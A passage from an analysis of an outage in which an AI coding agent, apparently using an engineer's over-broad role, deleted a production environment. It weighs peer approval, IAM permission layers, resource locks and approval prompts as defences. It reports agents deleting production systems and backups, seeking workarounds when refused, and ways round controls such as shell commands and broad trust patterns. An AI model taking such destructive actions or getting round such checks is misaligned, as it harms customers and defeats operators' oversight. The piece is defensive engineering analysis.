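- It moves on to the rest of that area, usually replacing no more than a third of the machines at a time.
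- It goes from region to region in waves of increasing size, starting with a region that has little traffic.

Within a region, the pipeline changes only one Availability Zone (a separate group of data centres) or smaller unit at a time. AWS calls this one of the most important rules for its own releases. Before moving to the next stage, the pipeline monitors for problems for at least an hour after the one-box stage and at least 12 hours after the first regional wave. If an alarm goes off, the pipeline automatically restores the previous version. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

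A team can shorten the waiting times for an urgent fix only after Amazon's principal engineers have closely reviewed the change, and the fix still passes through every stage.

An engineer with direct access to production can bypass these pipeline safeguards. If the engineer, or an agent using the engineer's role, sends a command to delete a database, there is no code change for the pipeline to block. The command takes effect on the whole database at once, with no one-box stage or waiting time. Automatic rollback reinstalls the previous version of the software, so it doesn't help if the environment that ran the software is gone.

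This probably explains how the December change could go ahead without a second person's approval, even though the company's pipeline already required one. If the employees' account is right and the Cost Explorer team used a pipeline like Liguori's, the change must have bypassed it. The new rule on "production access" was therefore probably meant to cover changes made directly to production, outside the pipeline.

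AWS had recommended caution about that route for years. In the same comments to NIST, AWS advised government agencies to keep people from accessing systems directly as far as possible, and to build tools that allow only the minimum set of acceptable operations. After the outage, Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that engineers should generally be unable to run any commands in production. Middleton took the incident as a sign of how much access AWS engineers have.

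### How two-person approval works

AWS has not described its new procedure, but systems of this kind usually have the same five steps:

1. **Request.** The engineer names the system, the role and the length of time needed.
2. **Purpose.** The engineer gives a reason, often with a link to a bug report or alarm, so that a colleague can check that the problem is real.
3. **Review.** A colleague approves the request, refuses it or asks for something narrower.
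4. **Time-limited access.** The system issues temporary credentials, which stop working after, say, an hour.
5. **Log.** The system records who asked, who approved and what commands followed.

AWS's public documents describe parts of such an approval process. For one of its software projects, AWS says a maintainer and a reviewer start each release together, the pipeline needs manual approval before publishing, and the credentials last for only one step of the job. In comments to NIST, AWS recommended time limits, extra monitoring and "appropriate friction" for emergency ("break-glass") access to production. Amazon's internal tools may work differently.

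Agents complicate the review step because an agent acting under its operator's name could file a request that the same operator then approves. The log would contain a request and an approval, but only one person would have considered it. To prevent this, the system has to identify requests that come from agents and require approval from a person other than the operator.

The time limit is also less effective with agents. An expiry time works well against forgotten permissions, such as a role that an engineer needed in March and still holds in December, but it does little against a fast mistake. An agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds, so a one-hour limit would have made no difference.

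### What the reviewer approves

Suppose Cost Explorer is showing some customers last month's figures. At 10:00 an engineer requests two hours of production access, giving the reason "fix out-of-date figures in Cost Explorer". A colleague sees that the bug is real and the engineer is on the right team, and approves the request. At 10:20 the engineer gives the bug report to an agent. At 10:35 the agent deletes the environment in order to rebuild it, having judged that to be the quickest fix.

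The engineer followed the rule, and the colleague made a reasonable decision based on the facts available at 10:00. The approval did not prevent the deletion because it came 35 minutes before any person or agent had proposed one.

The company could instead require approval of a written plan. The agent would investigate with read-only access, then list the steps it intended to take. A plan that included "delete and recreate the environment" would probably alarm a reviewer who knew customers were using the system. But a vaguer plan, such as "redeploy with corrected settings", could describe the same operation and sound harmless. The agent might also change course after approval if a step failed, so the company would need another control to restrict it to the approved plan.

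The strictest option is for the reviewer to approve the exact change. CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds resources from a template, can first produce a "change set", which lists the resources it will add, modify or remove and marks any it must replace. If the agent's new template would replace the production database, the reviewer would see the database's name with a note that CloudFormation will replace it. CloudFormation would not make any of the changes until somebody executed the change set.

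| What the reviewer approves | What the reviewer sees | Would it have caught the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The engineer, the system and the reason | No, because the agent had not yet chosen to delete anything |
| A written plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Probably, if the plan mentioned deletion and the agent kept to it |
| The exact change | Each resource to be changed, removed or replaced | Yes, if the reviewer read the list and understood it |

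Even a change set doesn't always show the reviewer exactly what will happen. For some resources, it shows only that CloudFormation may need to replace them. Change sets also cover only creating and updating a group of resources. Deleting the whole group is a separate command, and an agent can delete a database without using CloudFormation at all. To approve the exact change in those cases, the reviewer would need to see the command itself.

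If Quinn's unconfirmed account of a CloudFormation replacement is correct, a change set could have shown the danger in December. It is harder to tell from the employees' account, because "delete and recreate" might mean a template update or a series of direct commands.

AWS's wording suggests that the second person approves access, which is the weakest of these options against an agent that changes its plan. Approving access would work much better under some other accounts of the December incident. Quinn's column in The Register suggested that the engineer was in production by mistake. An engineer who believes they are in a test system has no reason to request production access, so under a strict rule the deletion would have failed for lack of approval. The rule might also have exposed the misconfigured role, since a colleague asked to approve that role might have wondered why the engineer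 needed permission to delete.

The approval rule works only if it covers every role that can reach production. Many companies would attach the approval step to roles labelled as production roles. If somebody accidentally gave a test role access to production, an engineer could use it without triggering the approval. Amazon said a misconfigured role caused the outage. A more reliable design attaches the approval to the production system, so that it rejects any unapproved command, whatever the role.

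In the earlier formula, approving access mainly lowers the chance that someone holds a role that permits deletion, while approving the exact change lowers the chance that nobody stops a deletion the agent has chosen. So if Kiro's choice was part of the problem, a rule about access leaves much of the risk in place.

### How well people review agents' changes

Any form of peer review works only if the reviewers pay attention. Companies don't publish records of production access approvals, so most of the evidence comes from code review on GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software. There, a person or agent proposes a change in a "pull request", which others can comment on, approve or reject.

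*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects. Of the reviewed requests, 59% had reviews only from other AI tools, 10% only from people, and the rest from both.

In projects that had pull requests from both people and agents, 29% of the agents' requests had no review, compared with 35% of the human ones. The study's counts also imply that a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human ones. So the low overall review rate for agents' requests has more to do with which projects use agents than with reviewers ignoring agents' work.

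The reviewers' comments did differ. In those shared projects, about 26% of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human requests. A person steering an agent may not be assessing its work independently. The researchers' category for ordinary human review is also loose, because it includes one-word replies such as "done".

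A company can require review, as AWS has, but ensuring that reviewers are careful is harder. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 agent pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. They divided each person's reviews into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest group to 42.4% in the latest, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

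Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human work in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against the idea that the agents had simply improved.

However, the study doesn't rule that idea out, because it didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, and all four main agents received updates that year. The fall in comments is weaker evidence of carelessness than the researchers suggest, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems also writes fewer comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no sign that agents' changes carried a higher risk of bugs once projects had accepted them. If that holds here, some of the extra approvals were probably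 deserved. But that paper covers only accepted changes, and a low average rate of bugs is weak evidence about rare, severe mistakes like deleting a production environment.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human and AI pull requests. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI's change and 19.4% a human's. These answers are self-reported, though, and the survey always put the human version of each question first, which may have encouraged people to contrast the two.

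An experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, casts doubt on whether developers exercise such caution in practice. The researchers asked 385 developers to accept or reject code revisions labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label made no statistically detectable difference, but more complex code made developers more likely to accept a wrong revision.

A second reviewer may also miss defects that pass automatic checks. In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a visible failure, and sometimes a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while remaining highly confident. They were operating the agent, so the result applies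 only indirectly to a second reviewer, who might be more sceptical but would also know less about the task.

These findings apply only partly to production approvals. A code reviewer looks for a subtle error in possibly hundreds of lines, whereas someone approving a change to production may need to notice only that a database is on a list of things to delete. That should be easier if the list is short and the deletion stands out. The experiments suggest that each request should be simple, because complexity led people to accept errors, and that deletions and replacements should be clearly marked, because people responded to visible signs of trouble. A reviewer who has to find one replacement among 200 routine changes may miss it, as people in the experiments missed the hidden defects.

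Reviewers may still approve requests out of habit. If an engineer's last 50 requests for access were all reasonable, a colleague has little reason to examine the next one closely. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person, and a company could apply both measures to production access.

### Whether there are enough reviewers

Quinn's main objection to Amazon's rule is that peer review requires "the very humans Amazon has been laying off by the thousands". There is some evidence that teams were already stretched. The Financial Times's March article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, mentioned earlier reporting in which engineers said job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day.

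Agents could make the shortage worse, because one engineer can now start far more work than a colleague can check. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, said a single engineer on the team might have as many as 50 agents running at once (Doerrfeld, 2026, *One engineer, 50 agents*). AWS also encourages customers to leave agents alone for longer. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which agents investigate incidents, sort tickets and move software between systems without active supervision.

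Reviewing agents' work already takes more effort in some respects. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human code. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Pull requests probably spent most of that time in a queue, and open-source reviewers don't work to a company's schedule. But a 13.5-hour delay during an outage would be about as long as the Cost Explorer outage.

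Very few actions need a second person's approval. Routine releases go through the pipeline, where code review already applies, and many of an agent's actions only read information.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of actions matters. The number of full-time reviewers a company needs is:

reviewers = requests per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose one engineer runs 50 agents, each making 100 tool calls an hour, and each review takes three minutes. Reviewing all 5,000 calls would take 250 people. If 3.1% of the calls do more than read, as with the agent that investigates alarms for Somarouthu's team, reviewing those 155 would take about eight people. If one in 100 of those 155 would delete or replace something in production, and only these needed approval, a colleague would receive one or two requests an hour and spend less than five minutes on them. An agent that writes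 code would probably change things more often than one that investigates alarms, but even several times as many requests would be manageable.

Kam told Doerrfeld that the Kiro team distinguishes "two-way doors", decisions that are easy to undo, from "one-way doors", which are hard to undo and get more scrutiny. Kam was talking about product design, but the distinction also suits production commands. Restarting a server is usually a two-way door, but deleting a database may not be. Somebody has to classify the commands in advance, which is difficult because a harmless-looking one, such as a small template change, may replace a database.

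Quinn also described the rule as a review of all AI-generated changes. The objection is much stronger against that than against the rule AWS announced, which requires approval for production access. If agents write most of a team's code, reviewing all of it would be an enormous job. Approving production access is much less work, at least for teams that release through a pipeline and rarely access live systems by hand.

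Using AI to review AI would relieve some of the pressure, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. AWS offers a more specialised tool, a release-readiness review by its DevOps Agent. A post on AWS re:Post, the company's community site, describes it as a way to catch changes that pass every test but would still fail in production. The tool reviews changes before they are merged into the main code, so it would not check a command that an agent sends directly to a live system.

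Staffing is therefore a weak argument against peer review for production access, but it does raise concern about which version AWS chose. Approving access takes little time because the reviewer does not check what happens next. If the approval covers an engineer's whole session, and that engineer is running 50 agents, one colleague's brief check at the start lets all 50 act in production. Approving each destructive change would take more of the reviewers' time, and they would need to know the system well enough to recognise a dangerous replacement. Experienced engineers are most likely to have that knowledge, but their time may be the hardest to spare at a company that has cut staff.

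## Limits on what an agent is permitted to do

Permissions limit an agent even when nobody is watching it, whereas a colleague's approval only helps if the colleague notices the problem in time. AWS checks every command against the permissions of whoever sent it, so an agent without permission to delete an environment can't delete it, even if a colleague has approved its session. How well this works depends on whose permissions the agent uses.

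### Inherited and separate permissions

An agent that uses its operator's role can do whatever the operator can do. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools this way. A company can instead give the agent its own identity and role, and decide separately what that role allows.

A tool that runs on an engineer's computer can easily inherit the engineer's permissions, because it can use the credentials already stored there (the keys or temporary passes that identify a person or program to AWS). In its 2026 security post on agent access, AWS warned that without other controls, developers often give agents the developers' own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role. Companies make such roles broad because they trust engineers to recognise a production system and leave it alone, but an agent gets the same permissions without that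 judgement.

AWS's description of the December outage is compatible with this. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", which could equally mean a shared role or a personal one.

Letting an agent inherit an engineer's role is risky even when every role is correct, because some engineers' roles rightly include permission to delete. Correcting the misconfigured role that Amazon blamed would not limit those engineers' agents, and the company can't narrow an inherited role without also restricting the engineer.

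Giving the agent its own role solves that problem but can create another. If the agent's role has broader permissions than the operator's, a junior engineer could use the agent to do something the engineer isn't permitted to do. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, and AWS lists it among the familiar risks that also apply to agents.

AWS addresses agent permissions in the Agentic AI Lens, a collection of advice for customers who build or run agents. One part of the lens, *Agent identity and permission management*, says that an agent acting for a user must stay within that user's permissions but should never take on the user's credentials. Instead, the agent passes along a signed record of who the user is. The service that receives the request can then check the identities of the agent and the user, and allow only what both are permitted to do.

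A separate identity doesn't guarantee separate permissions. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, another part of the lens, warns that people often confuse the two. A company could give an agent its own name in the logs but still grant it all of its operator's permissions. If the agent then deleted a database, the company could identify it from the logs, but its permissions would have allowed the deletion.

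### How AWS decides whether to allow an action

AWS's permission system is called Identity and Access Management (IAM). Its policies list allowed or forbidden actions, and several policies can apply to the same command.

| Layer | Who usually sets it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Role's own policy | An administrator | Grants permissions |
| Permission boundary | A security team | Caps what the role's policy can grant |
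| Session policy | The person or program that starts a temporary session | Narrows the role for that session only |
| Organisation-wide policy | Central administrators | Caps what everyone in an AWS account can do |
| Explicit deny | Anyone who writes one of the policies above | Forbids an action, whatever the other policies allow |

A permissions boundary grants no permissions by itself. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user whose boundary covers three services and whose only policy allows creating users. That user can do nothing, because the boundary and the policy have no actions in common.

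In simplified form, an action succeeds only if every layer that applies allows it and none explicitly denies it:

permitted actions = (role's policy ∩ permission boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organisation-wide policy) − explicit denies

The symbol ∩ means "allowed by both". If a company hasn't set one of the three caps, AWS skips that step. AWS can't skip the role's own policy, because it refuses anything that no policy allows.

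Suppose an engineer looks after a CloudFormation stack, the group of resources that CloudFormation builds from one template. The engineer's role includes this statement, in which the asterisk after "cloudformation:" stands for every CloudFormation action:

```
{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "cloudformation:*",
  "Resource": "*" }
```

The engineer wants an agent to find out why the stack is misbehaving. The software that starts the agent requests a temporary session with the same role and attaches a read-only session policy:

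```
{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["cloudformation:Describe*",
             "cloudformation:List*",
             "cloudformation:Get*"],
  "Resource": "*" }
```

The agent reads the stack's settings and history, decides that rebuilding would be quickest, and sends the command to delete the stack. AWS finds no explicit deny. This example has no organisation-wide policy or permission boundary, and the role's policy allows the command. But the session policy allows only commands that describe, list or get information, so AWS refuses the deletion.

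The session policy applies only to the agent's session, so the engineer can still delete the stack by hand. This makes a session policy more convenient than narrowing the engineer's role. It also protects against the mistake Amazon described, because the agent couldn't have deleted anything, however broad the engineer's role was.

An extra layer helps less if it tends to fail at the same time as the others. In the earlier hypothetical example, an agent caused an outage once in 10,000 tasks. If a separate cap on the agent's permissions is wrong one time in 100, for unrelated reasons, outages fall to one in a million tasks. But the same administrator might write both policies, or copy both from the same faulty template. If the cap is wrong in half the cases where the role is wrong, outages fall only to one in 20,000.

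The simplified rule has exceptions. Some resources, such as storage buckets, can have their own policies. AWS (2025) explains, in documentation for a separate European cloud, that such a policy can grant access directly to a particular session even if the session policy and the permission boundary don't mention the action. An explicit deny still overrides the grant. So a company that wants to be sure an agent never deletes something should explicitly deny deletion, not just leave it off the list of allowed actions.

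### Locks on the resource itself

A team can also protect the resource directly. CloudFormation's termination protection makes any attempt to delete a protected stack fail and leaves the stack unchanged. It applies to everyone, including an agent with an inherited role. According to AWS's *Protect CloudFormation stacks from being deleted*, it is off by default.

Anyone with the right permission can also turn off termination protection. The engineer's role in the example allows every CloudFormation action, so an agent with that full role could turn off the protection with one command and delete the stack with the next. A person blocked by the protection would probably stop and wonder why it was there, but an agent that has settled on deletion may look for a way around it. The protection is much stronger if agents can't use any role that can remove it.

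Termination protection also prevents only the deletion of a whole stack. CloudFormation can still replace a database if an engineer or agent changes the template in a way that requires a new one. Nested stacks, which are stacks inside a larger stack, have a similar gap. According to AWS's documentation, nobody can delete a protected nested stack directly, but CloudFormation will delete it if an update to the larger stack removes it. So if Quinn's unconfirmed account of a CloudFormation "teardown-and-replace" is right, termination protection would have prevented the outage only if Kiro had tried to delete the whole stack.

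CloudFormation has other protections that partly fill these gaps, and AWS recommends combining several in its guide to them. A stack policy can restrict what an update does to particular resources. A deletion policy can tell CloudFormation to keep a resource, or save a copy of it, when someone deletes the stack. Preserving the database wouldn't have kept Cost Explorer running if Kiro had deleted the servers around it, but it could have shortened the 13-hour outage by leaving less to rebuild.

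### AWS's advice on agent access

The 2026 security post is AWS's most detailed public advice on permissions for agents. It has three principles for agents that reach AWS through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent a set of tools and carries out the agent's requests.

**A company should assume that an agent could use every permission it has.** AWS describes several ways this could happen. An agent told to clear out temporary files might mistake production data for them. An agent studying storage costs might wrongly conclude that nobody uses some data and delete it to save money. An outsider might plant instructions in something the agent reads, or tamper with one of its tools. Narrow permissions help in all of these cases, so a company doesn't need to predict which one it will face.

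AWS tells customers to consider both what an agent's task requires and how much damage the agent could do if it went beyond that task. Engineers call the extent of that damage the blast radius. They usually reduce it by applying least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. AWS says a company should decide which resources an agent may delete and what other safeguards should apply.

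AWS recommends creating roles for agents that are narrower than the equivalent human roles, but an engineer who sets up a coding agent may still choose a broader one. The control AWS described in its February statement, printed in The Decoder, similarly depends on users, who configure which actions Kiro can take. Permission boundaries and organisation-wide policies are set by a central team, and the engineer can't waive them.

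The options also depend on who controls the agent's code. A company that writes its own agent can have it request a new session for each tool, with only the permissions that tool needs. A customer who uses Kiro as supplied can't change how it requests permissions, so the customer has to choose a suitable role before Kiro starts. Amazon makes Kiro, so it could use either method for its own engineers.

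**Rules can distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.** When an agent works through an MCP server that AWS manages, AWS adds a marker to each request that the server sends on to other AWS services. A company can then write a rule such as "deny deletion if the request has this marker". The engineer could still delete a file by hand, but an agent using the same role could not. Only this method in the post separates an agent from its operator when both have the same permissions. Because AWS adds the marker, the agent can't forge or remove it. Companies that run their own MCP servers have to add a similar marker themselves and make sure nobody tampers with the server.

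AWS acknowledges a gap in rules that block marked deletions. Kiro and similar tools can also run shell commands. If the agent deletes a file that way, the request goes straight to AWS with the developer's credentials and no marker, so these rules don't block it.

Nobody has said publicly which route Kiro took in December. If it ran shell commands, as coding agents often do, a rule based on markers would have made no difference. AWS suggests removing the shell from agents that don't need it. That is reasonable for an agent that only answers questions about storage costs, but a coding agent uses the shell to build and test software and would be much less useful without it. Coding agents therefore need narrow credentials in the shell as well, because even if an engineer gives the MCP server a limited role, the agent can still use any administrator credentials available in the shell.

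### The December arrangement on AWS's scale

The Agentic AI Lens sorts ways of managing agents' identities and permissions into five levels. These are the parts that matter most here:

| Level | Typical features |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Some agents and people share roles; permissions are broad; logs don't clearly separate agents from people |
| 2. Emerging | Each agent has its own role and logs show its activity separately; permissions often drift from what the agent needs |
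| 3. Defined | Organisation-wide policies help stop agents from taking on human roles; agents use short-lived credentials with session policies |
| 4. Proactive | A permission boundary caps every agent's role; agents get high-level permissions only temporarily |
| 5. Optimized | The company continuously checks permissions against actual use and tests them with simulated attacks |

If the employees' account is right, Kiro used its operator's role in December, which is the central feature of the lowest level. The lens lists an agent taking on a user's role as a common fault, because the agent gets the user's full permissions for the whole session and the logs no longer show clearly who did what. AWS rates the risk of not separating agents from people as high.

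The match is only partial, because Level 1 also includes permanent keys that many agents share and permissions that nobody reviews, and neither has been reported at Amazon. The lens is advice to customers and doesn't describe any Amazon team. AWS may have written it after the outage, perhaps partly because of what its engineers had learned. But AWS now advises customers against the arrangement that its employees described.

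### An earlier credential that allowed too much

An overly broad credential had already caused AWS trouble in July 2025, when an outsider got malicious code into the Amazon Q Developer extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code.

The weak point was CodeBuild, an AWS service that automatically builds and tests software. To build and test the extension, CodeBuild held a token for the extension's public GitHub repository. According to a bulletin from AWS (2025), an outsider can attack such a setup by submitting a pull request with code that searches the build system's memory for the token. CodeBuild runs the code automatically, and if the token has write access, the outsider can then add code to the repository without the project's approval.

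According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an "inappropriately scoped" token let an outsider add malicious code to the extension, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. AWS distributed that version to users, but the code contained a syntax error and couldn't run. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released a clean version. It also advised customers to review write permissions on such tokens and revoke any that weren't absolutely necessary.

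TechTarget connected this case with the December outage, describing both as misconfigurations involving an AWS AI coding tool. The comparison is fair with respect to permissions, because in both cases a credential allowed more than its job required, and narrower permissions would probably have prevented the harm. But the July case involved a deliberate attack, and no agent chose a bad action, so it is better evidence that AWS sometimes granted overly broad permissions than that its agents behaved badly.

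If the planted code had run, it could presumably also have inherited each developer's permissions by using whatever credentials it found on their computer. For some users, those would have included access to production. A typing mistake by the attacker, rather than AWS's permission controls, prevented this.

### Amazon's own layers of policy

By June 2026 Amazon was describing a much stricter arrangement for its own agents. The Next Web reported from Brandwine's interview with The Register that Amazon gives every agent its own identity and applies three layers of policy:

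- fixed bans on destructive actions
- a maximum set of privileges for each agent
- a policy generated for each task, based on what the user is trying to do

These limits closely resemble the IAM features described earlier. A fixed ban works like an explicit deny, a maximum set of privileges like a permission boundary, and a policy for each task like a session policy. Brandwine didn't say whether Amazon uses those features or has built something else.

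Suppose an engineer asks an agent to upgrade one of a team's databases. The maximum might let the agent work on any database the team owns. The policy for the task would narrow that to the one database and the commands an upgrade needs. The ban would stop the agent from deleting a production database even if both of the other layers contained mistakes. If Amazon had applied such a ban to Kiro in December, and it had covered whatever Kiro deleted, it would have blocked the deletion despite the misconfigured role.

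Generating a policy for each task is the most ambitious part and probably the hardest to get right. The policy has to exist before the agent starts, but the agent chooses its steps as it goes. It can get stuck if the policy allows too little and do damage if the policy allows too much. It is also hard to tell from a request such as "fix the out-of-date figures" which permissions the fix will need. The other two layers limit the harm a bad task policy can do, which is a good reason to have all three.

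Amazon's arrangement in June appears very different from the one employees described in February. On AWS's scale, Amazon would have gone from having a feature of the lowest level to having several features of the third and fourth levels. Amazon may have made the change after the outage, in which case it could be one of the unnamed "numerous safeguards". It may also have been introducing the system gradually and not yet have covered Kiro in December. Or its agents may already have had their own identities but still used their operators' permissions. Brandwine gave no dates in The Next Web's account, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

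These layers don't stop agents from looking for a way around a refusal, the problem Brandwine described. Amazon got "dramatically better results" by telling the agent that the action would affect production and instructing it not to cause a production impact.

A plausible reason is that an agent given a bare refusal learns only that one command is unavailable, so it sensibly tries another. An explanation rules out the harmful result, whichever command would cause it. If the agent is told that customers depend on a database, it has a reason not to delete it, empty it or replace it through a template.

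Brandwine gave no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. An explanation is also weaker than a permission check, because the agent can misunderstand or ignore it. The two work best together, because the permission check blocks the actions it was written to forbid and the explanation makes the agent less likely to find one that nobody anticipated.

### An agent that mostly reads

Somarouthu's team uses an agent with narrow permissions to investigate alarms. When an alarm creates a ticket, a program starts a separate, unattended Kiro session to investigate it. Somarouthu wrote in August 2026 that the session has its own credentials and read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. If the agent requests administrator access, it gets an error. The team also doesn't let it resolve tickets or change their severity, so a person still makes those decisions.

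The agent is useful despite these limits. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because an AI model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on call only had to read it and decide what to do.

In another case, an alarm seemed to show that a new model had run out of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the part of the system that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. It then used its read-only access to check those groups' limits and found a bug in another system the service relied on. Somarouthu thought an engineer could have done the same, but not on a weekend night in the middle of an incident.

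Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read information, which suggests that read-only access covers most of what an investigation needs. That share is high partly because the agent can't change production, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would have made changes if it could.

The evidence comes from one team, writing on the website of the product it works on, though the team was fairly open about the agent's failures. Investigation is also unusually well suited to read-only access, while fixing what the agent finds requires more than read-only access.

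The team's solution is to have the agent write the fix without applying it. Somarouthu said the agent increasingly drafts code changes and adjustments to alarm thresholds, which a person must review. If the team releases its software the way Liguori described, those changes then go through Amazon's older safeguards for ordinary releases, including tests, gradual rollout and automatic rollback.

### What narrow permissions cost

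Narrow permissions make agents less useful. If an agent finds the cause of an outage at night but can't apply the fix, customers have to wait for an engineer to wake up and do it. The Next Web described a conflict between employees, who want powerful agents with broad access, and security teams, who want to limit both the agents' power and their access.

Broad access may be worth the risk, depending on how much damage an outage would do. As a rough calculation, suppose that letting an agent apply its own fixes saves an engineer 15 minutes per task and causes a serious outage once in 10,000 tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, the company saves 2,500 hours and suffers one outage. Some managers would accept that if the outage were like December's, which took down a billing tool in one country for half a day, but almost nobody would if it were like the October 2025 failure, which took down a database service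 that thousands of companies rely on.

The company can also give agents broad access but ban a few dangerous actions. If only one task in 100 requires deleting something in production, a ban on deletion means that engineers must finish 100 of the 10,000 tasks by hand. That takes 25 hours and keeps 99% of the savings. These figures are invented, but a fixed ban on a few dangerous actions should work much better than making every agent read-only wherever agents rarely need to do anything destructive.

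A ban on deletion that applied everywhere would get in the way of routine rebuilds in test systems. The simplest solution is to keep test and production systems in separate AWS accounts and forbid deletion only in production, which depends on every system being in the right account. The ban must also cover template changes that replace a resource.

For the rare task that requires deletion, a company can grant the permission briefly and then remove it. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends this approach, known as just-in-time access, along with credentials that expire automatically. If a colleague has to approve each grant, peer review would cover the deletion as well as access.

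Well-chosen limits tend to loosen over time. When AWS refuses a command, the quickest way to get the agent working again is to add the missing permission. AWS's lens warns customers against doing this without asking whether the agent should have needed it. Each addition may look harmless, but an agent that began with read-only access can end up able to change or delete things across several services. AWS's security post recommends reviewing agents' roles every quarter and removing permissions they no longer use. Between reviews, the engineers who approve additions have to notice that the agent's access is growing, and a busy team will be tempted to leave the new permissions in place.

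## Controls that depend on the engineer: prompts, training and accountability

Some controls that Amazon has pointed to, unlike permission limits, work only if the engineer running the agent acts well. These controls are prompts for the engineer to approve an action, staff training, and a rule that a named person is accountable for what the agent does.

### When Kiro asks for approval

In a February statement printed by The Decoder, AWS defended Kiro by saying that it asks for authorisation before "any action" by default. Kiro's documentation supports this for commands, but not for every action.

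Engineers can use Kiro in a code editor or from the command line. The editor's default mode is Autopilot, according to a March 2026 copy of Kiro's *Autopilot* page. In this mode, Kiro creates, edits and deletes files without asking but asks before it runs a command, according to Kiro's *Permissions*, which now calls the mode "Accept file changes". Users who also want to check the edits can switch to Supervised mode, in which Kiro pauses after each round of file changes. The command-line version asked more often. It needed permission for everything except reading files, according to its documentation, also from March.

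Deleting a cloud environment requires a command or a request to AWS, so either version should have prompted the engineer for approval first. But these pages date from about three months after the outage, and the defaults in December may have been different.

Users can easily change the default. When Kiro proposes a command, the user can run it, edit it, reject it, or choose "Run and Trust", which also approves similar commands in future. As of June 2026, according to Kiro's *Terminal integration*, Kiro checked only the start of a command against a list of trusted patterns. A user who trusted every command starting with `npm`, a tool for installing software, therefore also trusted a line that began with `npm install` and then ran something unrelated. Kiro's newer permission system splits such a line and checks each part.

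A broad pattern is still risky. Suppose an engineer is tired of approving `aws cloudformation describe-stacks`, which only reads information. Kiro's command-line version can offer to trust that exact command, any command starting with `aws cloudformation`, or any command starting with `aws`. The second option also covers `aws cloudformation delete-stack`, so an engineer who picks it lets Kiro delete a whole group of resources without asking.

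Users can also turn off all the prompts with the "trust-all" setting. Kiro's *Security considerations* warns against using it in production because Kiro may misread a vague request. For example, Kiro might shut down running servers if asked to "optimize" them. The same warning includes the statement, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro."

An employer can now override these choices. Kiro's guide for administrators describes a policy file that can forbid a type of command or require a prompt before it runs, whatever the engineer's settings allow. The file can only add restrictions, and if its format is invalid, Kiro blocks every action until somebody fixes it. An ordinary user account can't edit the file, though an engineer with administrator rights on the computer presumably could.

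With this file, a company could require a prompt for every command that starts with `aws`, or forbid `delete-stack`. But these rules match the text of a command, so they could miss a deletion inside a script that the agent writes and then runs. AWS's own permission check doesn't have this weakness, because it applies to the request that reaches AWS, however the agent sent it.

Administrators may not have been able to force prompts at the time of the outage. Kiro's *Governance*, an overview updated on 11 March 2026, covers controls on which AI models and MCP servers employees can use, but doesn't mention forced prompts. This is weak evidence, since an overview may leave things out. If the feature didn't exist yet, a customer couldn't have used it to stop engineers from switching off the default that AWS cited in its defence.

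### What the December engineer may have seen

It is not publicly known whether the engineer in the Cost Explorer incident saw a prompt or had disabled it. If the deletion went ahead without one, the engineer may have trusted a broad pattern earlier or turned the prompts off. If there was a prompt, the engineer may have clicked "Run" without reading it.

If the engineer turned off approval prompts, a rule requiring them might have prevented the outage. If the engineer instead approved the deletion, another prompt would have helped only if it got more attention or explained the danger better.

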